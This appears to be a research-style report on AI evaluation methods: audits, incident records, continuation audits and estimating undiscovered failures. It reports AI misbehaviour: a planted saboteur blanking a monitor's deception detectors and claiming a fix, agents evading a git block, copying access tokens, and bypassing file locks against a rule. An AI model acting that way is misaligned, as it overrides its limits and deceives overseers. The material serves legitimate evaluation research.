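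The pattern was clearest when researchers connected two copies of the model and told them little more than that they had complete freedom. At least 90% of these conversations soon turned to consciousness or the models' own existence. By 30 turns, most had reached spiritual themes, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or empty messages to represent silence. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, the interviewer compares the pattern to a feedback loop. This seems reasonable, since each copy was replying to text that already tended toward the same themes.

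Outside idle conversation, the model also drifted into this state within 50 turns in about 13% of the audit interactions where it had a particular task or role, including harmful ones. In one case, while an auditor was trying to provoke dangerous reward-seeking, Opus 4 began by planning a secret network on the dark web and ended by writing short lines of Buddhist-style verse.

Evaluators designing a targeted test would probably not have looked for this behavior, because Anthropic had not trained the model to do it and it resembles none of the usual categories of harm. Even a test for it could have missed it under the wrong conditions. When the two copies could end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before anything mystical happened. A five-turn test of whether the model could discuss consciousness sensibly would also have missed it.

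Anthropic's audit had some structure, with 207 seed instructions and ten scoring dimensions. But some of the seeds asked the auditor and target to talk freely as AI systems, and one dimension covered anything bizarre. The researchers also extended some conversations from the usual 32 turns to 100, and these longer runs generally produced the spiritual behaviour. Evaluators could add a few loosely defined cases and some longer runs to almost any scheme.

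It is less clear how much the finding matters for safety. Anthropic discussed it mainly as a question of the model's welfare, and in the example above the drift interrupted a harmful plan. But it could be a nuisance or worse in an agent working unattended for days. Anthropic seems to have later begun measuring it routinely, since *Model Welfare Assessment*, a summary of its findings on Mythos Preview, lists a reduction in spiritual behaviour among the automated audit's results.

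People exploring freely found nothing comparably surprising. Before launch, Anthropic asked its employees to spend at least an hour exploring the Claude 4 models and report anything unexpected. They submitted over 100 formal issues, including sycophancy and lying about the output of code, but none raised a major new concern about alignment. The company took this as weak reassurance about ordinary use in AI research. The exercise provides less evidence about failures that appear only after long, unattended conversations.

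### Looking for saboteurs among five models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether Anthropic's audit would catch a model that was sabotaging the company. They prepared five models, three of them saboteurs, from a version of Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. To train the saboteurs, the researchers took real requests from Anthropic's staff, had another model write replies with instructions to do damage, and removed those instructions from the training examples. They called these models "overt" saboteurs because they had not trained them to evade an audit.

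The auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 seed instructions, using the same settings as a real pre-release audit. A human auditor, Sam Bowman, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others.

In one transcript, someone asked a saboteur model to fix a crashing program that monitored AI models for misbehaviour. The saboteur changed the program's functions for detecting deception and self-preservation so that they found nothing, then reported that it had fixed the crash.

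The automated results alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged sabotage correctly in the individual transcripts, but this evidence disappeared from its overall report and average scores. If 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 10 for sabotage instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.08, which is easy to miss if the model also misbehaves in many minor ways. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself, and the score for bizarre behaviour was particularly useful. A catch-all category can therefore help auditors find a fault that also has its own category.

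This search was only partly open-ended, because Bowman knew he was looking for saboteurs, even though he did not know what form the sabotage would take. Five models are also a small sample, and random guessing would classify all five correctly about once in 32 attempts.

The two innocent models made the game harder because they misbehaved more than the version of Sonnet 4.5 that customers used. If they had behaved better, average scores would have been enough to identify the saboteurs. But the saboteurs also damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made the game easier by giving the auditor more chances to catch them.

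Even so, the audit missed some evidence. When the researchers had one saboteur continue the words "The next time I'm deployed," it announced a plan to sabotage Anthropic. Bowman had not found this during the game. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly sabotaging the company, but they are much less confident about a model that hides its intentions, recognises the audit, or does slightly worse work that could pass for honest error. They had not seen their agents investigate that last kind of sabotage effectively, because it requires comparing average performance across many tasks.

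### Measuring a behaviour once it has a name

A transcript of a model misbehaving shows that the model can fail in that way, but not how often it does. Anthropic describes its summer 2026 research on agents as a snapshot of what it finds when it actively looks for failures. If an investigator rewinds a conversation and tries ten approaches until one works, the finding is important, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

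Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, explain how Anthropic's Bloom tool measures frequency. A researcher names a behaviour, describes it precisely and can add example transcripts. The tool then works in four stages:

1. One model studies the description and writes an account of what the test should measure.
2. A model invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, each with a user, a setting and instructions for the target.
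3. Another model plays out the scenarios, inventing the user's messages and the results of any tools.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a further model summarises the whole set.

Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Unlike Petri, Bloom does not go back and try a different approach when the target behaves well. The researchers used it to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and encouraging users' delusions. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, and the whole project took only a few days.

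Bloom clearly separated the model with a planted behaviour from an ordinary one for nine of the ten behaviours in Anthropic's work on auditing agents. It failed on self-promotion because the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the model instructed to do so. This may also explain some of the evaluation agent's trouble with the same behaviour. Comparing a model with an older one can make a fault look normal if both have it, so evaluators should also decide whether the absolute rate is acceptable.

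Bloom's rates depend on how researchers set it up. A model that was supposed to grow more cheerful during a conversation scored about six points higher than an ordinary one when Claude Opus 4.1 played out the scenarios, but about one point higher when GPT-5 did. When several Claude models were ranked by how much each favoured itself, the order also changed with how much reasoning the testing model did, although Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a result with the full settings that produced it. They also warn that Bloom is poorly suited to checking whether code works or a task is finished, because its judge may be unable to verify either.

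Before researchers can use Bloom to measure a behaviour they found with Petri, someone has to describe that behaviour correctly. AuditBench's investigator saw growing cheerfulness and labelled it sycophancy. If a researcher had given Bloom that label, it would have produced hundreds of conversations about sycophancy and might have given the model a good score.

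## What do records of real incidents and real use add?

People or AI models made up most of the scenarios in these audits. A library of real cases starts from failures that somebody saw, so it can include problems that no scenario writer would have imagined. But it leaves out every failure that nobody noticed or reported.

### Where real cases come from

Public incident databases collect news reports and submissions from the public. The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains a large, community-driven one, the AI Incident Database, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The database accepts alleged harms and near misses, whereas the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an incident as an event that led to actual harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that databases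 with different definitions may capture different events.

The other source is a developer's own records of how people use its models, such as the past Codex tasks that OpenAI replayed with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic and OpenAI also monitor their internal traffic. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes two of the cases the companies reported. Mythos 5 got around a block on the command "git" by giving the command another name. GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another computer to restart a stalled job, although the user had only asked it to keep the job alive.

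News reports usually identify who was hurt but give little detail about what the system did at each step. A developer's records contain the full conversation and the thousands of ordinary conversations needed to work out how often a failure happens.

### What risk lists leave out

Many lists of AI risks assume that the AI works. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) call this the "functionality assumption". They found that ethics guidelines discuss the danger of criminals misusing capable systems but rarely mention that a product may not work. Real cases make that omission obvious. For example, Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly flagged over 20,000 cases as unemployment benefit fraud.

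The researchers started with a database of more than 800 cases. They kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a system described as AI or data-driven had caused harm by failing. They tagged each case with what went wrong, then merged and grouped the tags over several rounds, which produced four categories:

- **Impossible tasks:** no system could do the job, such as detecting criminality from someone's face.
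- **Engineering failures:** developers design or build the system badly, or leave out safety features.
- **Failures after deployment:** the system breaks down in new conditions, under attack or when people use it in unexpected ways.
- **Communication failures:** sellers exaggerate or misrepresent what the system can do.

A red teamer who is trying to elicit harmful text has no reason to ask whether a product's task is possible. However, the taxonomy can't show how much AI harm comes from broken products, because the researchers selected cases where the technology had failed. Their view that fears of losing control of AI were "extremely premature" also holds up poorly, since by 2026 evaluators had to deal with an agent that attacked a real software project during a test.

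*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares risk lists with incidents more directly. It sorts three collections into the same categories: risks developers mention in the documents published with their models, risks researchers have proposed, and 869 cases from the AI Incident Database.

| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
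| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that experts underestimate such harms because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. But the columns measure different things, since a risk that one person mentions once may cause hundreds of incidents. The last row is especially hard to interpret, because researchers may worry too much about lost jobs and inequality, or newspapers may rarely report them as AI incidents.

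Real cases also reveal failures outside the model. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children. In one, a school's weapon detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. A benchmark would record this as an ordinary false alarm, but it became dangerous because nobody had to confirm it before the police responded.

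The researchers gave each incident one main cause. They blamed the way people deployed or governed the system in 59% of cases, misuse in 22%, and the model's behaviour in 15%. They consider these figures provisional because their coders often disagreed about causes. Even so, the figures suggest that evaluators who test only a model will miss much of what goes wrong in products. Similarly, red teamers in the STAR comparison rarely tested the everyday advice that real users flagged.

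### From cases to categories to tests

Evaluators can turn cases into tests in four steps:

1. They search a database and discard cases that are irrelevant or too vague.
2. They record what went wrong in each case and group similar failures into categories.
3. They choose a category and write tests based on its cases.
4. They run the tests on a model, or on a filter meant to protect its users.

Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, followed a similar procedure but took the first set of categories from experts. Kong used five guidelines from psychologists and child safety organisations to build a taxonomy with six headings, including mental health, privacy and education, then searched two incident databases for risks that the experts had missed. A keyword search returned about 250 incidents, of which 90 were relevant, and most of these fit the existing headings.

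Kong's explanation is that reported incidents are often extreme, and experts probably know about those already. The order of the work may matter too. Raji and colleagues derived their categories from the cases, whereas Kong already had a taxonomy when reading incidents and may have filed unusual ones under the nearest heading.

For the tests, Kong used 13 education incidents in which someone had interacted with an AI system. A language model read each incident's title and description and wrote five harmful requests that a student might have made. Kong added 65 harmless requests and gave all 130 to three versions of Llama Guard, a filter that sorts messages into safe and unsafe. The filters caught only 48% to 51% of the harmful requests. Two of them passed a request for a way to cheat on a maths test as safe.

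This result probably reflects the filters' categories more than their accuracy. Cheating accounted for 37 of the 65 unsafe requests, and a filter trained to catch violence or sexual content is unlikely to block it. The incidents were still useful because they exposed a disagreement about what "unsafe" means for a child.

Evaluators can also test a filter on the original conversations. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected publicly reported chatbot failures and checked whether existing filters would have prevented them. The filters left a significant gap in protection. Misinformation was the most common hazard in the collection.

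To rebuild an incident accurately, a tester needs to know what caused it, but outsiders seldom know. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) labels incidents by the system's goal, its technology and the technical cause of the failure. News reports usually make the goal clear, but annotators often have to infer the cause using expert judgement and similar incidents that others have already labelled. They therefore mark each label as "known" or "potential", and about half the labels on the first 41 incidents were "potential". A wrong guess could influence the labels on later incidents, so testers who rebuild an incident should try more than one possible cause.

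Court records are another source of cases, and they often give more detail than news stories. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) uses public US court cases instead of invented scenarios to test whether agents would help with crimes. This bases the tests on things people have really done, but it leaves out crimes that never reached a court.

### Failures that never reach the record

Suppose the invented coding agent tells a customer that all nine tests pass when it has run only two. Before this can appear in a public database, the customer has to discover that the other seven tests were not run, realise that the agent is to blame, and tell someone outside their company. A journalist or database editor then has to consider the story worth recording. Most failures of this kind will probably never reach a public database.

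Some failures are much more likely than others to go unrecorded. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looked for reports of AI scheming on the social network X, notes that confidentiality may prevent professional developers from sharing transcripts. Less technical users may not recognise model behaviour worth reporting. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies because they rely on media coverage.

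Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, show how large the gap can be. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users sought support. To do this, they combined estimates of how many Americans used chatbots each month with two rates OpenAI had published. The first was the share of its weekly users who had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 0.15%. The second was how often different models responded badly to challenging conversations of this kind.

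| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The number of database entries rose sixfold, while the estimated share of bad responses fell from 60% to about 33%. These estimates suggest that chatbots had become safer to talk to but many more people were using them. Someone who looked only at the database would think that chatbots had become more dangerous.

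The estimates are rough, since they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. They may also be too high, because the rates of bad responses came from conversations that OpenAI considered challenging. But even if the 2025 figure were a hundred times too high, there would still be 40,000 bad responses, compared with 12 database entries.

Evaluation failures are particularly unlikely to be reported. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, sorted 50 incidents by the part of the system that failed. Only five were evaluation failures, such as a benchmark whose questions had leaked into the training data. Bajaj calls this a "substantial undercount", because broken evaluations give no warning and contaminated benchmarks don't lead to lawsuits. When customers are harmed, the record usually describes the harm but not the test that should have predicted it.

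The argument is convincing, but the 10% figure is a poor starting point for an estimate. Fourteen of the 50 incidents were composites that Bajaj built from failure patterns at companies, and evaluation failures made up 14% of the 36 real ones. Bajaj also chose the incidents, so neither percentage measures how common such failures are. Nineteen of the real incidents set off no alert, and people found them through audits, manual reviews or complaints. This suggests that many similar failures remain undiscovered, but we can't estimate how many from these incidents.

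Slow and private harms are also under-reported. In the data of Jiao and colleagues, sexualisation was by far the most common kind of harm to individual children, with 316 cases, but the researchers warn against concluding that it is more common than emotional dependence on a chatbot. Parents and police can report a fake nude image that spreads through a school. Dependence may develop over months of conversations, none of which breaks a rule, so a test that scores one reply at a time would miss it too.

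Harms that have not happened yet can't appear in an incident record, although near misses can give some warning. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely track near misses, while AI has no widely used system for doing so. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident mostly requires actual harm. California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Evaluators still need to invent scenarios for dangers such as AI-designed pathogens, because the tests are meant to find the danger before a real case occurs.

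### Continuing real coding sessions

Real records can also make invented tests more believable. In November 2026, Lim and Neo introduced Continuation Audits, which take a real coding session, cut it off partway through and let an AI auditor continue it. The target model receives the real history, so the auditor doesn't have to invent a convincing project and user.

The sessions came from SWE-Chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents. Lim and Neo selected 100 from 41 software projects, leaving out any with known misbehaviour. A language model chose a natural place to cut each one. The auditor then played the user and supplied the results of the target's commands for up to three exchanges. It steered the session towards one of three situations:

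- **Colleague's credentials:** the target's own login stops working while it is submitting code, and a colleague's login is in a nearby file.
- **Locked file:** the user asks for a change to a file that turns out to be read-only.
- **Only questions:** the user asks things like "why is this slow?" but never requests a change.

A judge model read the whole transcript but scored only what the target did after the cut. Lim and Neo tested three models in three situations on each of 100 sessions, for 900 audits in total. Each model overstepped most often in a different situation.

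| Situation | What counted as overstepping | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's credentials | Using the colleague's login | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 6% | 1% |
| Locked file | Getting around the lock | GPT-5.6 Terra, 94% | 87% |
| Only questions | Changing files | Kimi K3, 31% | 6% |

Only Kimi K3's lead is clearly too large to be due to chance. The next model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, changed files in 15% of its question-only audits. Some of these changes were minor. The judge was instructed to count any edit, and a person who checked ten of its verdicts for this situation disagreed with three, all because the target had edited only comments or notes.

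The high rates for the locked file are also less alarming than they look, since a model might reasonably think the file's permissions were set by mistake. Lim and Neo repeated those audits with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never broke the rule, but Kimi K3 broke it in 13 of 100 audits. In one, it acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint and then looked for ways around it. These violations are much stronger evidence of a problem than the original rates of 87% to 94%.

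The models rarely voiced suspicion during the audits, and did so no more often than in real work. The researchers scanned every transcript for signs of evaluation awareness and found five audits in which the model seemed unsure whether the situation was real. No model stated outright that it was being tested. The same scan flagged one of the 100 original sessions.

Lim and Neo also used Kissane and colleagues' realism test. The continued sessions won 42% of the time against other real sessions, and their unaltered originals won 43%. Sessions that a Petri auditor built from scratch for the same three situations won 29%. The comparison used only ten of the original sessions, but it suggests that starting from a real session makes an audit considerably more convincing.

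The misbehaviour rates warrant some caution. Claude models wrote the agent's side of every original session, so the three targets, none of them a Claude model, were continuing another model's work. A DeepSeek model served as both auditor and judge, which may have affected the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In some audits, the target never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's login, so the 1% to 6% rates partly reflect a lack of opportunity to misbehave.

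Using real sessions also did little to widen the range of bad habits the audits could find. Lim and Neo chose the three situations themselves, so a model with some other bad habit could have passed all 900 audits. To discover new habits, evaluators would need to read many real sessions without deciding in advance what to look for.

### Who can see the records

Developers can do this with their own traffic, but outside evaluators usually can't. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) warns that when incident reports stay inside companies, outsiders can't analyse them or hold developers accountable. Outsiders also can't calculate rates. *Scheming in the wild* concludes that the true frequency of scheming can't be determined without developers' internal monitoring data. Mengesha and colleagues could make their estimate only because OpenAI had chosen to publish some figures, and they found nothing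 comparable from Google about Gemini.

The figures companies do publish can also mislead. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that these figures depend on how much a company invests in detection and mix harms that occurred with harms the company prevented. A developer that improves its monitoring may therefore appear to have a growing problem. Monitoring also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

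New reporting laws will help regulators more than outside researchers. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but nobody has to publish the reports. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, cover only a few developers and the most serious events, and don't require public disclosure either.

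Developers have good reasons not to publish private conversations, which may contain medical details, passwords or company secrets. They can still give selected evaluators access under confidentiality agreements, as Anthropic did when it let METR search transcripts for unreported incidents. This doesn't work for open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because the developer has no central record to share. For those models, volunteers' transcripts such as those in SWE-Chat may be the best evidence available, though people who agree to share their work may use AI differently from people who don't.

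## How can evaluators estimate what their scheme has missed?

Tests, incident databases and companies' records all omit some failures, and counting the failures they contain can't show how many are missing. Biologists face the same problem when they estimate an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If many animals in the second batch carry marks, the population is probably small. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, since the 1970s to estimate how many faults remain in a program.

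### Estimating from the overlap between two searches

Suppose two teams search the same model separately. The first finds A failures, the second finds B, and C failures appear on both lists. The estimated total is

N = (A × B) / C

For example, the first team finds 30 failures in the invented coding agent, and the second finds 24, including 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If the second team also found 40% of all the other failures, its 24 findings are 40% of a total of 60. Together the teams found 42 different failures (30 + 24 − 12), so about 18 remain undiscovered.

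Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, give the conditions for this method to work. Both teams must face the same set of failures, so the developer must not patch the model between the searches. All failures must be equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The teams must also work independently. If they share ideas, the estimate will again be too low, and if they divide the subject between them, it will be too high.

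Someone also has to decide which findings describe the same failure. If a strict reviewer accepts only 8 of the 12 matches, the estimated total rises from 60 failures to 90, and the number still to find rises from 18 to 44.

### Why two teams with one taxonomy can't see its gaps

Suppose that the agent has 100 failures and that the taxonomy leads testers to only 60 of them. Two teams use the taxonomy, and each finds 30 failures, with 15 in common, so the formula gives a total of 30 × 30 / 15 = 60. Together the teams have found 45 failures, so they conclude that they have missed 15. They have actually missed 55, including the 40 that the taxonomy doesn't lead testers to.

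The formula correctly estimated the number of failures that teams using the taxonomy could find. The overlap carries no information about the other 40, because neither team could have found them. Adding more teams with the same taxonomy would make the estimate of 60 more precise but no closer to 100.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how much it can matter when logs miss the same actions. Theodoro used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log. Two of the logs depended on software that Theodoro shut down and restarted at the same moments, so they tended to lose the same actions. A third record showed the final state of the agents' environment. Of 300 planned runs, 277 were usable, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of them with all three records, but in only 10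 with just the two similar logs. In other tests the estimate failed and nothing in its output showed that it had.

### How well the method worked on software

Early evidence for capture-recapture in software inspection was weak. Briand and colleagues describe a study in which Eick and colleagues had no document with a known number of faults, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought they did. The fault tree experiments give reason to distrust that kind of check, although Briand and colleagues also cite a study in which inspectors judged their own thoroughness quite accurately.

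For their own test, Briand and colleagues used eight requirements documents that software professionals at NASA had inspected. Each document had 15 to 29 known faults. They grouped the inspectors' results to form teams of different sizes and compared each team's estimate with the true number of faults.

With two inspectors, the estimator most like the simple formula was about 45% too low at the median. If the same error applied to the coding agent, an estimate of 60 failures would mean there were really about 109. With three inspectors, even the estimator the researchers recommend was more than a quarter too low. They advise using at least four inspectors and an estimator that allows for some faults being harder to find than others. They also tried scaling up the estimates to correct for past errors, but the errors varied too much between documents for this to work.

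*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a 2004 review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, found that most evaluations recommended the same estimator, but that the field still needed practical experience with it. *Estimating the number of components with defects*, by Stringfellow, Andrews and colleagues, is one case study of practical use. It reports that capture-recapture and two other kinds of method worked "quite well" for estimating how many parts of a program would show faults after release.

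An AI evaluation team with only two searches should therefore treat the result as a rough minimum, unless the searches deliberately covered different ground.

### Counting how often something new turns up

A related family of methods needs only one long search. Ecologists use them to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The best known, the Good-Turing estimate, is

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total observations

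If 200 test sessions produce ten kinds of failure that each appear only once, about 5% of further sessions should reveal a new kind. The search is probably far from complete if one-off failures keep appearing, but once evaluators keep seeing the same failures, they have found nearly everything that search can find.

The usual margins of error for this estimate assume that the tester decided in advance how many sessions to run. A tester who checks the results after every session and stops when they look good will too often stop too early. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a method that remains valid however often the tester checks the results.

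They tried it on 5,001 coding sessions from SWE-Chat, the public collection that Lim and Neo also used. An AI model described the failures, and software grouped them into 538 categories. The researchers then drew sessions at random to imitate testing. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten further sessions would show a new category of failure.

That is a lot of testing for a modest assurance, and the result depends on how finely the researchers divided the failures. With 538 categories, many failures are almost unique. With ten broad categories, new kinds of failure would soon stop appearing, and the team could stop testing much earlier without having learned any more about the agent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on what counts as a new failure. The guarantee also ignores severity, so an unseen failure that deletes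 a customer's database counts the same as one that misnames a file.

These estimates are also limited to what the search that produced the data could find. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses a similar method to estimate how many possible prompt changes a search has not yet found, states that its estimates cover only what the same sampling process has not yet drawn. A random sample of real sessions is still a better basis than tests written from a taxonomy, because nobody chose the sessions to fit its categories. But a person or model has to recognise each failure, and the sample has to resemble future use.

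Such methods are still uncommon in AI evaluation. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the Good-Turing estimate to measure how much of a system's use involves situations with too little supporting data. Theodoro mentions two uses of capture-recapture. One estimated how complete a security audit by language models was, and the other counted labelling errors found by AI judges, but its margins of error were too wide to improve on a simple count.

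### What other checks can detect

Evaluators more often use simpler measures of coverage, each of which detects a different kind of gap.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Filled cells in a grid | Combinations that nobody has tested | Failures that fit no cell, or more failures in a filled cell |
| Spread of test topics | Tests that bunch around a few subjects | Whether the tests were any good, or which subjects matter |
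| Planted faults | How often evaluators find faults of that kind | How often they find kinds that nobody thought to plant |
| Failures found after release | Real gaps in the scheme | Failures that are very rare or that nobody recognises |
| Overlap between two searches | Failures that the searches could have found but didn't | Failures beyond the reach of both |

A grid can look complete after very little testing. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a coverage score that counts how many of six threat categories the attacks activated, so one success in each category is enough for a full score. The paper also measures how far each attack is from known examples, which helps show whether a search is just repeating old attacks. However, an attack that differs from the known examples may still expose only a weakness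 that evaluators had already found.

A passed test can also hide a failure, because a model may respond differently each time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) explains that a model that fails a test with probability p has a (1 − p)^N chance of passing N runs in a row. The invented team ran each checklist item five times. An agent that fails an item 10% of the time would have a 59% chance of passing all five runs, and one that fails 1% of the time would have a 95% chance.

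Measuring the spread of topics is most useful when evaluators have something to compare it with. The STAR researchers found a gap in everyday advice only because they could compare their topic clusters with conversations that real users had flagged.

Evaluators can estimate how many faults they have missed by planting some of their own, a method much like capture-recapture that Mills proposed for software in 1972. If testers find 15 of 20 planted faults (75%) and 30 natural ones, and both kinds are equally hard to find, there should be about 40 natural faults in total. Critics soon objected that planted faults are much easier to find, which would make the estimate too low. Detection rates can also fall as the number of faults grows. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), a Llama 3.3 model found 94% of planted security faults when each file contained one, but only 46% when each contained nine. A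 success rate measured on models with a single planted fault, as in AuditBench, may therefore be too high for a model with many.

The most direct check on a taxonomy is to look for new failures after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Before release, evaluators replay past conversations using the new model, add any new misbehaviour to their list of categories, and then freeze the list. After release, they search real conversations for anything important that the list lacks.

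The researchers knew of one significant new misbehaviour in the ChatGPT releases they studied. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They later found that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught this before release. For GPT-5.4, the search after release found no new category, but having the right category does not guarantee a good estimate of how often a failure happens. The misuse of the browser as a calculator occurred in 35.2 cases per 100,000 conversations, 21 times the 1.7 that the replay had predicted.

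The method also misses very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. If an automated audit can't detect some kind of misbehaviour before release, the same audit will probably miss it afterwards.

### Organising the second search differently

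Capture-recapture can work even if one of the searches has a large blind spot. In the earlier example, the agent has 100 failures and the taxonomy reaches 60 of them. The first team uses the taxonomy and finds 30. This time, the second team samples real coding sessions instead, and we assume it is equally likely to find any of the 100 failures. If it also finds 30, about 9 should already be on the first team's list, because the first team found 30% of all the failures. The formula then gives the correct total, 30 × 30 / 9 = 100.

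No real search is equally likely to find every failure, and two very different searches can produce an estimate that is too high. Suppose two schemes can each reach 60 failures, but only 20 of these can be reached by both. If each team finds half of what it can reach, they will have about 5 in common, and the formula gives 180, although the two schemes together can reach only 100. An estimate that is too high encourages the teams to keep testing, whereas two teams with the same taxonomy would tend to get one that is too low, which would give them a reason to stop.

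The number of new failures the second search finds is more dependable than the formula. In these examples, the second team adds 15 failures if it uses the same taxonomy, 21 if it samples real sessions, and 25 if it uses the very different scheme. A second search is therefore most informative when it is organised differently from the first, for example when a team that began with a taxonomy moves on to real cases or open-ended exploration.

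There is some evidence from AI security reviews that different methods miss different problems. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared AI reviewers with a rule-based scanner sold by the security company Snyk. Claude Opus 4.6 found every case the scanner reported of SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, but none of the insecure connections it reported. The AI reviewers also reported problems that the scanner had not, though some may have been false alarms. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, similarly argues that a single model tends to examine code "through the exact same lens".

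Giving people different instructions does not always make them search differently. In *Are the perspectives really different?*, Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) asked 30 students to inspect requirements documents from the viewpoint of a user, a designer or a tester. Each viewpoint had its own procedure, but the three groups did not differ significantly in which faults they found. They were all students on similar courses reading the same documents, so their shared background may have mattered more than their instructions. To get a different search, AI evaluators may need to change the people, the model that writes the tests or the source of the cases. In the CART experiments, changing the model that wrote the tests had a very large effect on the results.

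### What a different second search costs

If evaluators change their scheme for every model, they can't tell whether a rise in failures comes from the model or the scheme. They can avoid this by keeping the first search identical from one model to the next, varying only the second, and reporting the results separately. Without extra testers, though, the second search takes time from the first. If the invented team assigns two of its four testers to each search, the taxonomy gets half as much testing as before.

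Reviewing takes longer too. The teams can't share findings until both have finished, and then someone has to match two lists that may describe the same failure in different words. Unusual findings also need more checking. Snyk (2026) reports that AI reviewers raised 161 problems that the scanner did not, and 80 of these appeared in only one of five identical runs. Someone has to check each of the 80 to learn whether it is a real problem or a mistake.

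AI judges can do some of this work, but they make errors that evaluators must allow for. In one version of their method, Li and colleagues used an imperfect judge and checked a sample of its verdicts against trusted labels. This cut the number of trusted labels needed from 3,045 to 896, but required 8,943 test sessions instead of 3,045 for the same level of assurance.
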